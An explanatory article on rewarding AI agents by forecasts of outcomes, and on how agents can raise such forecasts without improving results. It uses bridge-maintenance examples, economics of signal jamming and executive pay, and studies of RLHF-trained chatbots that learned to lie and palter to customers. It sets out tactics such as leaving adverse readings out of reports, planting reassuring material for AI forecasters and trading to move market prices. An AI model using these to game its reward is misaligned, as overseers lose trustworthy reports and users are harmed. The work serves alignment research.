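# AI agents manipulating the forecasts used to reward their own actions

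## What does it mean to reward an AI by a forecast instead of an outcome?

A forecast-based reward is given to an AI system for the predicted consequences of its action, before anyone knows the real ones. This appeals to developers because many of the effects people care about arrive years after the action that caused them, or never become visible enough to measure. But the system gains from anything that raises the forecast, and improving the real outcome is only one way to do that. Forecast manipulation means raising the forecast without a matching improvement in the outcome.

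The agent is the AI system whose actions earn the reward (in some experiments, a person takes this role). The forecaster is the person, model or market that predicts the outcome of the agent's action.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which is large-scale trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number as its reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to take high-scoring actions more often. In theory, the agent can learn from delayed rewards, because the algorithm usually tries to maximize the return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the return as the discounted sum of all later rewards, G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For example, a drone that leaves a crowd of users to recharge its battery loses reward now but may collect more afterwards,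 and a well-trained agent makes the trip. But the algorithm can learn this only from trials in which the later rewards arrived, and it needs a great many trials.

Suppose an agent plans the maintenance of a city's bridges. The city wants no bridge to fail within ten years, so it would have to wait ten years to confirm that a plan had worked. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, put an agent through 10,000 trials, each covering up to 20 years for three bridges. Running these trials one after another on real bridges could take 200,000 years.

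In Gross's simulation, the agent earned one point each year, minus a penalty for the repairs it ordered, and earned nothing more after a bridge failed. The trained agent had a 3.5% chance of letting a bridge fail over the 20 years, compared with 0% for the best possible policy. The simulation stops after year 20, so a collapse in year 21 doesn't reduce the agent's reward. To test whether this had affected the agent's behaviour, Gross altered its inputs so that every year looked like one of the last four. The probability of a failure rose to 7.5%, as one would expect if the agent had learned to cut back on repairs near the end.

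A simulator is a kind of forecaster, and its rewards are only as good as its assumptions about deterioration. In Gross's case, those assumptions were artificial. The agent in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) also learns from a model of deterioration rather than from real bridges.

Some outcomes stay unclear no matter how long one waits. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) discusses the well-being of people who use chatbots, which changes slowly and is hard to observe at scale. Developers therefore train on signals that every conversation supplies, such as engagement, and the resulting assistants become good at keeping the conversation going. Engagement serves as a proxy for well-being without anyone having estimated well-being, whereas a forecast would at least be an estimate of well-being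 itself.

### Christiano's argument for forecasts

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that when an action's consequences are distant, there may be no real alternative to rewarding the agent by a forecast. He imagines an overseer, a person or a team, who has to score a single action that may matter mainly through its remote effects. For example, someone who cares only about human happiness may still want the agent to help with basic science that will one day improve cancer treatment. An agent rewarded for happiness itself would in principle discover the value of the science, but nobody can train an agent on 40-year trials. The overseer therefore has to predict what the action will lead to and base the reward on how good that would be. The overseer may first let the action go ahead and watch its early effects, since any evidence available for training can also inform the prediction.

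Forecasts of distant effects are noisy, and the noise can be larger than the difference between two similar actions. Christiano gives the example of an overseer who scores a cup of coffee by estimating how happy the drinker will be in a year with it, then without it, and subtracting the second estimate from the first. The overseer can avoid some of the error by comparing two proposed actions directly instead of scoring each separately, at least if the error in a comparison shrinks as the actions become more alike.

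Christiano concedes that under this arrangement the agent's grasp of long-term consequences can be no better than the overseer's. If the agent proposes a maintenance plan that would work for reasons the overseer cannot follow, it gets no reward. Some designs work within this limit and train the agent only on the overseer's immediate approval of each step. It is also not enough for the overseer to be more capable than the agent. In *Informed oversight*, jessicat (2016) gives the example of an agent that solves a Sudoku and outputs part of the solution. An overseer who is better at Sudoku may still be unable to tell whether the fragment belongs to any complete solution, because the overseer did not see the reasoning that produced it.

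Christiano also warned that a powerful agent will tend to find actions that exploit any flaws in its reward. The overseer can inspect each action before allowing it, but this doesn't stop attacks that the overseer fails to recognise or that do their damage during the inspection. Christiano's main hope was an overseer who is more capable than the agent and can see some of its reasoning. Training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to score well, so an agent can acquire a habit of misleading its overseer without intending to deceive anyone or representing its behaviour as misleading.

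### Who or what makes the forecast

The simplest forecaster is a human evaluator. For example, a bridge engineer might read the agent's plan and estimate the chance that no bridge will fail within ten years. This rating is foresight feedback, because the evaluator has to predict the consequences. With hindsight feedback, the evaluator gives the rating after seeing the consequences, real or simulated.

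A trained model can take the engineer's place, and one has done similar work at Spotify for some time. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender that has to identify podcasts that listeners will still be playing over the following 60 days. Waiting 60 days for each result would leave the system with no information about new shows, but the first clicks are a poor guide. A statistical model fitted to the full listening records of older shows therefore predicts the 60-day figure from the first days of listening and revises the prediction as more days come in. In a live comparison, the recommender that used these early signals did better than one that did not, and Spotify has put the method into production.

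McDonald and colleagues' 2023 paper, also titled *Impatient Bandits*, sets out when a learned forecast can properly stand in for the outcome. Write a for the action, r for the forecast that serves as the reward, and y for the eventual outcome. The main condition, the surrogacy assumption, is that y must be independent of a given r:

P(y | r, a) = P(y | r)

In the bridge example, the surrogacy assumption holds if all plans with a forecast of 95% are equally likely to keep the bridges standing, whatever is in them. Manipulation breaks this assumption because manipulative plans turn out worse than other plans with the same forecast. A further condition, comparability, requires that what the model learned from past data still holds for new cases. Spotify at least learns the true 60-day figure two months later and can correct its model, whereas the city would need a decade.

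The third candidate is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if every bridge survives the ten years. If it trades at 93 cents, observers read the price as a 93% probability that they all survive. Some of these markets use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it by a fixed rule as people buy and sell, so traders never have to wait for someone to take the other side. A city choosing between several plans could open a market for each one and use the prices to help it decide. This is called a decision market. The agent would collect its reward today, ten years before the traders are paid.

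The usual first test of a forecaster is calibration, meaning that events given a probability of, say, 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful as a reward. If 5% of comparable networks lose a bridge within ten years, a forecaster who gives every plan a 95% chance of success is well calibrated, but the agent learns nothing because good and bad plans receive the same reward.

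### How accurate AI forecasters are in 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. Most are language models inside a program that has them search for news, split a question into parts and combine several estimates. In October 2025, the best model in Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better.) By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on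 ForecastBench*. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares AI systems with past human forecasts rather than with people forecasting now.

That objection does not apply to the tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, where professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus reported that a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professionals by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the summer gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

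AI forecasts are also cheap, which matters because training requires many rewards. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he paid $8 for one and waited five minutes. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week. At those prices, one forecast for each of 10,000 trials would cost $80,000 from the AI and more than $100 million from the humans.

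A bridge agent's reward, though, depends on a harder question than the ones in the tournaments, because the forecaster must predict what will happen over ten years if the city adopts a particular plan. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, and that researchers there still thought them weaker than top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast can fail to capture what a plan would cause. If cities spend most on the bridges in the worst condition, heavy maintenance will be correlated with failure, and a forecaster who mistakes that correlation for causation will give low ratings to plans that help.

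Long-range forecasts are almost untested. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody can score them before 2040. The tournaments also leave out plans written by an agent whose own reward depends on the forecast. Their questions are about public events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

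### Three ways to raise the forecast

Suppose that the forecaster gives the current maintenance plan a 93% chance of getting every bridge through the ten years, and that this is correct. If the agent adds a repair that lifts the true chance to 95%, and the forecast follows, the reward has done its job. The agent could also reach 95% in these ways:

- It can mislead the forecaster. The agent probably writes the report that accompanies its plan, and it can leave out the readings from a cracked girder. If the forecaster is an AI system that searches the web, the agent can put reassuring material where the system will look.
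- It can choose actions that the forecaster misjudges. Here every statement may be true. Gross notes that routine inspections have difficulty detecting internal corrosion and scour, the washing away of the riverbed around a foundation. A plan that spends the budget on the surfaces inspectors see may earn a better forecast than one that spends it underwater.
- It can trade. If the forecast is a market price, the agent can buy the contracts that pay out when no bridge fails, and its purchases push the price up. It may lose money on the contracts and still come out ahead, because it has an outside incentive, a gain that a trader gets from the price itself, apart from the profit or loss on the trades.

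An AI agent doesn't need unusual abilities to trade. AI systems are already active on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the founder of one forecasting company used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. That founder was trying to predict outcomes correctly, not to move the forecast. Whether an agent would do better to trade, mislead or repair the bridges depends on how far the same effort moves the forecast in each case.

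### Forecasts that change events

A separate problem is that a forecaster can alter events so that its own predictions come true. Suppose the forecaster is rewarded for accuracy, and the city acts on its forecasts. The forecaster gives one bridge a 20% chance of surviving, so the council stops maintaining it. The bridge then fails, and the forecaster scores well.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised both problems in their comments on Alexander's essay. One worried that forecasts about colds could affect whether people improve their ventilation, and so change how many colds there are. Another suggested that a misaligned forecaster might steer governments with false predictions, and that other AI systems might plant misinformation where they know a forecaster will look. Only planting misinformation is forecast manipulation in the sense used here. These are conjectures, but the difference between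 the two problems matters for any remedy. A record of outcomes will expose manipulated forecasts, because they are wrong too often, if anyone can wait long enough to compile it, but it will count self-fulfilling forecasts in the forecaster's favour because they come true.

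## When does raising the forecast pay better than improving the outcome?

Manipulation earns more reward than honest work when it moves the forecast further for the same effort. Economists studied this problem in company managers long before anyone proposed forecast-based rewards for AI, and their models predict how much manipulation and how much honest work to expect. AI researchers can check whether the incentive to manipulate can exist at all by tracing how an action leads to a reward.

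### The path from action to reward

In the bridge example, the agent's plan affects the condition of the bridges, which affects what inspectors and sensors record. The forecaster reads these records and estimates how likely a bridge is to fail within ten years, and this estimate sets the reward. The plan also affects the records directly, because the agent writes the report that accompanies them and can choose repairs that inspectors will notice. Whether a bridge fails depends on its condition, but a failure doesn't change the reward, because the agent received it years earlier.

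Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw such chains as causal influence diagrams, which have arrows from causes to effects and mark the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it gains only from influencing things that affect its reward. It therefore has an incentive to control any variable on a path from decision to reward, unless the variable matters only because it informs the agent's own later decisions. The forecaster's information is on such a path but the ten-year outcome is not, so the agent gains from stronger bridges only to the extent that their strength shows up in the records.

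Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define this more exactly in *Agent Incentives*. Their test keeps the agent's plan fixed but replaces the forecaster's information with what it would have been under a different plan. If the expected reward changes, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over that information. In their example, a recommender is rewarded for clicks. It can get more clicks by choosing posts that suit a user's opinions or by changing those opinions, and the definition isolates the gain from changing them.

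Even with a second checker, the agent's actions can still affect its reward through the forecaster. Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider a human rater helped by an AI assistant that points out errors and attempts at manipulation. The assistant may make deception harder, but the agent still gains from misleading the rater, and now also from misleading the assistant.

A diagram can rule out an incentive, because without a path the agent has nothing to gain. But it can't show how strong an incentive is or separate honest work from manipulation. The real condition of the bridges is also on the path, so the agent has an incentive to control that too. To predict whether the agent will repair the bridges or doctor the report, we need to know the resources each would take.

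### Signal jamming

The economist Bengt Holmström modelled this problem for the labour market in 1982, and Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, applied the idea to managers who care about their company's share price. Economists call it signal jamming. A simple version for the bridges measures safety as a score, so that contributions to it can be added up. The outcome is

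y = θ + e

where θ, the agent's type, is whatever the agent cannot change, such as the state of the bridges it inherited, and e is its effort. The forecaster doesn't know θ, which averages zero, and sees only a signal:

s = θ + e + m + ε

Here m is gaming, meaning anything that improves the records without making the bridges safer, and ε is measurement noise. A sensible forecaster raises the forecast by b units for each extra unit of signal, where b is less than one because part of any high reading is probably noise. If the variance of θ is four times that of the noise, b is 0.8.

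Suppose the reward equals the forecast, effort costs c·e²/2 and gaming costs d·m²/2, so that each further unit costs more than the one before. Leaving out what it cannot affect, the agent maximises

b(e + m) − c·e²/2 − d·m²/2

A little more effort adds b to the reward and c·e to the costs per unit, so the agent stops when c·e = b. By the same reasoning it stops gaming when d·m = b. This gives

e = b/c and m = b/d

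With b = 0.8, c = 1 and d = 0.5, effort is 0.8 and gaming is 1.6. The agent games twice as much as it works because gaming costs half as much. The ratio of gaming to effort is c/d, so it does not depend on b. Better instruments would bring b closer to 1, which would increase both effort and gaming.

A forecaster who knows the costs can work out that the agent will game by 1.6 and deduct that amount. The average signal is 2.4, so the deduction leaves 0.8, the true average outcome. The agent would still be worse off if it stopped gaming. The signal would drop by 1.6, but the forecaster, who cannot observe m, would keep deducting 1.6. The forecast would fall by 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, while the agent would save only 0.64 in gaming costs. The table gives averages for each combination, with effort at 0.8 throughout.

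| Gaming the forecaster expects | Gaming the agent does | Forecast | True outcome | Forecast minus cost of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.08 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.6 | 0 | −0.48 | 0.80 | −0.48 |

Whatever the forecaster expects, the agent is 0.64 better off gaming. But when the forecaster expects gaming, the agent gets 0.16 instead of the 0.80 it could have had by promising not to game, if it had been able to. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma and describes managers as trapped. Good calibration is also no evidence that an agent has stopped gaming, since the forecaster in the third row is right on average.

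In this simple version gaming wastes resources but leaves the bridges as safe as before. In Stein's model it damages the outcome itself. Managers raise this year's earnings by giving up larger earnings next year, for example by neglecting customers whose loyalty would have paid off later. Investors can't see this because the money saved looks like ordinary cost control. A manager who plans to sell a fraction π of their shares at today's price goes on doing this until an extra dollar of earnings today costs

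(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

dollars next year. Here r is the discount rate and α is the weight investors put on current earnings when they forecast future ones. A manager with no interest in today's price has π = 0 and stops at 1 + r, which is best for the company. With r at 10%, π at 10% and α at 0.5, the cost comes to $1.83 instead of $1.10. The manager would turn down an investment with an 80% return.

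The pressure is weaker when current results reveal little about the future. Stein gives this as a reason start-ups can invest heavily while losing money. Investors don't expect a start-up's current earnings to predict much, so α is small.

### When the forecaster cannot correct for gaming

The deduction of 1.6 was right because the forecaster knew d. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) analysed a less well-informed forecaster, and *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) derives their model step by step. In it, investors know what it costs a manager to bias an earnings report but not how much the manager gains from a higher share price. Since the amount of bias depends on the ratio of gain to cost, uncertainty about the cost would also make it hard to deduct the right amount. This second kind of uncertainty is more likely to be the problem with an AI agent. The developers chose the reward, so they know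 that the agent gains from a higher forecast, but they may not know how easily it can get one.

Suppose that 1/d averages 2, as before, but varies between agents with a standard deviation of 1. Some agents now game more than others, and to the forecaster this looks like extra noise. If the variances of θ and ε are 0.8 and 0.2, the best linear forecast has

b = 0.8/(1 + b²)

which gives b ≈ 0.59. Real effort falls from 0.8 to 0.59, because the forecaster now trusts the signal less and so gives less credit for real improvements too. The average forecast is still correct, but individual forecasts are biased. An agent with 1/d = 3 games by about 1.78 while the forecaster deducts the average of 1.18, so its forecast is about 0.35 too high. An agent that finds gaming unusually expensive gets a forecast that is too low.

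New methods of gaming cause a larger error. If the agent in the original example finds a trick that halves d to 0.25, its gaming rises to 3.2. A forecaster who still deducts 1.6 will then forecast 1.28 too high on average, not just for some agents. Investors can learn from next year's earnings that they were too generous, but the city would find out only when bridges failed, and until then training would keep reinforcing the trick.

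### Can a scoring rule make honest work pay?

When the forecaster uses several signals instead of one, honest work can be the better strategy even if it raises each signal less efficiently than manipulation does, because it may raise all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out exactly when this is possible. In their example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. An hour of studying adds 2 units each to the test and the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 units to the homework alone.

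Suppose the same numbers apply to the bridges, so that an hour of structural repair adds 2 points to both the inspectors' rating and the sensor readings, an hour of painting adds 3 to the rating, and an hour of tampering adds 3 to the readings. The agent would need 40 minutes of painting and 40 minutes of tampering to match an hour of repair, so repair is the faster way to raise both scores. If the two scores count equally and every hour is as productive as the last, repair adds 2 points an hour to their average and gaming adds 1.5. But if the forecaster puts more than two-thirds of the weight on one score, the agent gains more by gaming that score and letting the bridges deteriorate.

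Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's general condition, a rule that rewards higher scores can induce the agent to do the desired work only if no mixture of other activities can match every score with less total effort. When the condition holds, a simple weighted sum of the scores is enough. If painting and tampering each added 5 points an hour, for instance, the condition would fail because the agent could match an hour of repair in 48 minutes, and no choice of weights would help. Whether the condition holds doesn't depend on how much effort the agent has available, although the right weights may.

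This is hard to apply to a forecaster for two reasons. First, the evaluator has to know every way of gaming and how well each one works, and a condition that held can fail when a new trick appears. Second, a forecaster who aims at accuracy chooses the weights that predict best, and these may fall outside the required range, which in the bridge example is between one-third and two-thirds. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that do not fully understand the scoring rule or the causes behind it. Hiding the rule offers little protection, though, because people can learn about a rule by observing its decisions, as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, and an agent in training observes thousands of them.

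Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that reliably rewarding improvement requires knowing what causes what. In their example, an employer scores job applicants on their contributions to open-source software. The rule will raise applicants' skill if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers simply contribute more, applicants will produce contributions without improving. The employer's existing data could look the same in both cases. Similarly, a bridge forecaster could mistake fresh paint for a cause of sound bridges if well-funded departments both paint and repair their bridges.

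Their proof shows that anyone who could always find a suitable scoring rule, or establish that there was none, could also work out the direction of every direct causal link. Suppose two variables, V and W, have such a link in an unknown direction, and we want a rule that raises W by getting people to change only V. That rule exists if V causes W, assuming that some change to a cause can always improve its effect, but not if W causes V. This doesn't make finding such a rule impossible, since experiments can also reveal causes.

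The forecaster doesn't have to ignore every symptom, either. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a rule that scores only a symptom still produces improvement, because changing the cause along with the symptom is easier than faking the symptom alone. For example, strain-gauge readings don't affect a bridge's strength, but scoring them still encourages people to strengthen the bridge if that is easier than tampering with the gauge.

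Their formal definition of improvement is lenient, however. It counts a rule as incentivising improvement if the average outcome is better after people respond to the rule than before. The agent that puts 0.8 into work and 1.6 into gaming would pass, even though gaming produces two-thirds of the rise in its signal. The definition doesn't measure the extent of forecast manipulation, which depends on how much of the rise in the forecast is matched by a rise in the outcome.

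An evaluator who lacks causal knowledge at first may be able to acquire it. *Gaming Helps!* (2020) describes a decision-maker who learns which features affect the outcome by watching what happens when people change them in response to a rule. For the bridges, the evaluator would again have to wait for the outcomes.

### Managers whose pay depends on the share price

Company managers have faced this incentive for decades. Much of their pay is in shares, and a share price is in effect a forecast of the company's future profits. Research spending lowers earnings now and brings in money years later, so a chief executive who wants a higher share price this quarter can cut the research budget.

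In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) tested whether companies invest less when more of their chief executive's equity vests. Executives usually can't sell the shares and options they receive until these vest several years later, and many sell some soon afterwards. Companies mostly fix the vesting dates years ahead, so the dates are unlikely to reflect investment opportunities in the quarter when the equity vests. The sample covered 26,724 quarterly observations of companies and their chief executives. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, annual growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets. That is 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. In the same quarters, analysts raised their earnings forecasts and companies issued more good news about earnings.

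Edmans and colleagues tested two other explanations for the cuts, though they regard neither test as conclusive. If the executives were cutting waste, one might expect other signs of efficiency, but the researchers found no change in sales growth or in the ratios of costs to sales. The second explanation is that boards had timed the vesting for quarters with few good investments. The result held when the researchers counted only grants at least two years old, which would have required boards to predict a bad quarter far ahead. The cuts were concentrated in companies with few institutional investors, which fits the signal-jamming model if institutions put less weight on current earnings and so have a lower b.

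*Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, by Ladika and Sautner, examines 723 companies that let their chief executives' options vest early to avoid a new accounting charge on unvested options. The rule took effect at different times depending on when a company's financial year ended, so Ladika and Sautner could compare otherwise similar companies. Investment fell by $14 million at the median company that accelerated vesting. Earnings and share prices rose in the short term, and over the next year the chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

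These studies don't show whether investors saw through the cuts, as investors do in Stein's model. If they had, the shares should not have done predictably badly afterwards. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2019) found that, among companies buying back their own shares, one standard deviation more vesting equity was associated with annualised returns 0.61% higher in the two quarters around the purchase, then 1.11% lower in the first year after it and 0.75% lower in the second. Takeovers followed a similar pattern. In June 2012 the software company Bazaarvoice bought its closest competitor, its share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. Seven months later the US government sued to undo the deal, and the price eventually fell below $7. Bazaarvoice executives had written internally that they wanted to eliminate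 their main competitor, but analysts had not mentioned the legal risk. The market's correction therefore appears incomplete, although the average error is small.

Some investment cuts have a more charitable interpretation. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models managers who, after a temporary setback to their company, cut investment to show investors that the business is sound. The cut is still wasteful, but it gives investors accurate information.

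The comparison with AI training is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The executives studied by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen had an average of $5.7 million in unvested equity, compared with $785,000 vesting in a quarter, so they would bear some of the cost of damaging the company. They also had reputations to protect. An agent whose whole reward is the forecast has no such stake. In Stein's formula this is π = 1, where there is no limit to how much future value the agent will sacrifice to raise the forecast. It would continue until it had nothing left to sacrifice or the forecaster noticed.

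A chief executive already knows that cutting research raises earnings, but an agent has to come across a trick during training before the reward can reinforce it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes between an incentive, which concerns what the best possible policy would gain, and an intention, which concerns why an agent chose the policy it has. Everitt and Hutter also treat incentives as a guide to what increasingly capable agents will do, and note that actual behaviour depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance as well. For an AI agent, d therefore reflects both how hard a trick is to discover and how hard it is to carry out. Experiments that train AI systems to give advice, and check whether the advice becomes misleading, can help estimate the difficulty of discovery, which data on managers' pay can't.

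## Can an agent raise its score by misleading the forecaster?

An agent can raise its score by misleading the forecaster if the forecaster relies on it for information. Several groups have trained language models on people's immediate ratings, and the models usually became more likely to mislead, though nobody told them to. Most of these experiments used small models and simulated people. Tests on models from 2026 show that AI forecasters are easy to mislead too. The researchers supplied the misleading material, so the tests don't show that an agent would learn to produce it.

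### Lies and selective truths

A rater has to observe an agent's behaviour before judging it, and Ward and colleagues point out that this gives the agent a chance to influence the judgement. Often the agent also supplies the observations. The bridge agent can invent a clean inspection in its report, exaggerate the effect of a repair or leave out the readings from a cracked girder. An auditor could expose the invented inspection by asking for the original record. The omitted readings are harder to detect, because everything that remains in the report may be true. Misleading people with true statements is usually called paltering. A financial adviser palters by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk.

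Agents also leave out information when they have nothing to gain. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that noted a constraint in its private reasoning but omitted it from its reply, and the customer cancelled. When another version of the agent mentioned the constraint, the customer decided not to cancel. Training will reinforce such omissions if they earn better ratings.

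### Why an immediate rating is a forecast

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more common. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot which television to buy and rates the conversation as soon as it ends. The television hasn't arrived, so the rating depends on how good the customer expects it to be. This kind of rating is called foresight feedback, and the chatbot can improve it by raising the customer's expectations.

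Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the problem mathematically. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and s the state of the world, including what the televisions are really like. EU(s, z) is the benefit the customer can expect if the world is s and they act on z. The foresight value averages this benefit over the customer's own beliefs b:

V_foresight(z) = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

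The hindsight value averages it over the predictions P of a world model, an AI system that simulates what happens next:

V_hindsight(z) = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s)

The conversation affects both values through z, because it influences what the customer buys. It also affects the foresight value by influencing how good the customer thinks the purchase is.

Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. A suitable television at the lowest price is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one model has 8K, and the customer buys it, 95% sure that it does, the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. A simulator with the correct specifications gives a hindsight value of −1. An honest chatbot gets 0 under both kinds of feedback because the customer buys nothing, so lying raises the chatbot's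 score under foresight feedback and lowers it under hindsight feedback.

### Chatbots that recommend televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested this on three tasks in which a chatbot advised customers on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each customer had an essential requirement and chose among three options, each described by a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the descriptions, although some features were unspecified. The customer could see at most the prices and had to ask the chatbot about the rest.

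The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes. For each task the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between two conversations. Under immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared the conversations before learning the outcome of its choice. Under hindsight feedback, the customer first learned the outcome, for instance whether the product had the required feature.

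The researchers measured true utility separately from satisfaction. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. For any other customer, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,440 scored 0.8.

As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell below zero. In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true utility of −0.71. On average, its customers would have been better off buying nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have made one. Training with simulated hindsight instead gave a true utility of 0.18 and a satisfaction of 0.41.

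Those figures come from PPO, a training algorithm that lets the model keep trying new answers. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, did less damage when trained on immediate ratings, leaving true utility at −0.51, possibly because continued trial and error gives a model more chances to find answers that please the rater. Llama-3-8B showed the same divergence between satisfaction and utility on restaurants and courses.

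Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and chose whether to keep it. Afterward, everyone gave a second rating.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
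|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the first row would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, participants' true utility did not correlate significantly with their first ratings.

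The human study is more convincing than the simulations, but it was a five-minute exercise with imaginary purchases. The researchers assigned the requirements, and participants chose from fixed questions and read answers generated in advance. A separate check found that the simulated customer's preferences matched the human majority's, but it also covered only ten scenarios. The models are several generations old, and newer ones could be more honest after the same training, or better at misleading people.

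The tasks also rewarded lying unusually well, since the chatbot was the customer's only source of information and often had bad news to give. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found much smaller effects when they trained two models of similar size to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to at most 1.43% for one model and from 2.28% to at most 2.60% for the other. People also preferred the trained pitches, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons. The results for social media posts were less consistent. Training increased one model's disinformation from 1.66% to as much as 4.79% but reduced the other's from 7.78% to as little as 5.53%. The size of the effect therefore varies a good deal with the task and the model.

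### How much of it is lying?

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot makes false claims because training has confused it about the facts. They returned to the shopping task and controlled what Llama-3-8B knew about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the model claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

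The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its belief. After training, what the model told customers depended much less on these beliefs, but the beliefs had not deteriorated as much. The model could still tell which products had the feature but was less likely to report it accurately.

Paltering also became more common, and after training it did more harm than unverified claims. A reply that paltered was associated with a fall in the customer's utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, allowing for three other kinds of misleading language. The fall associated with unverified claims barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. If this result carries over to the bridge agent, checking whether each sentence of its report is true would miss the most damaging kind of deception. The estimate is uncertain because an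 AI judge decided which replies counted as paltering, and human labellers agreed only slightly more often than chance on labels of this kind.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

An agent that already knows the outcome can still raise its score by misleading a rater who sees only part of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a year before the shopping experiments. In their main example, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages. A rater who finds no errors in the log must guess whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the agent learns to hide the error messages.

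Let J be the true average value of an agent's behaviour and J_obs its average value as the rater sees it. If O is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the value and U the average amount by which the rater underestimates it, then

J_obs = J + O − U

Suppose training finds the behaviour that looks best, but a different behaviour is actually best. The behaviour it finds has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one, so its O − U must be higher. This means that O has risen, U has fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues call the rise in O deceptive inflation. If U falls, the agent has sacrificed real value to make a good impression, which they call overjustification. For example, the bridge agent might spend repair money on documenting repairs it has already made.

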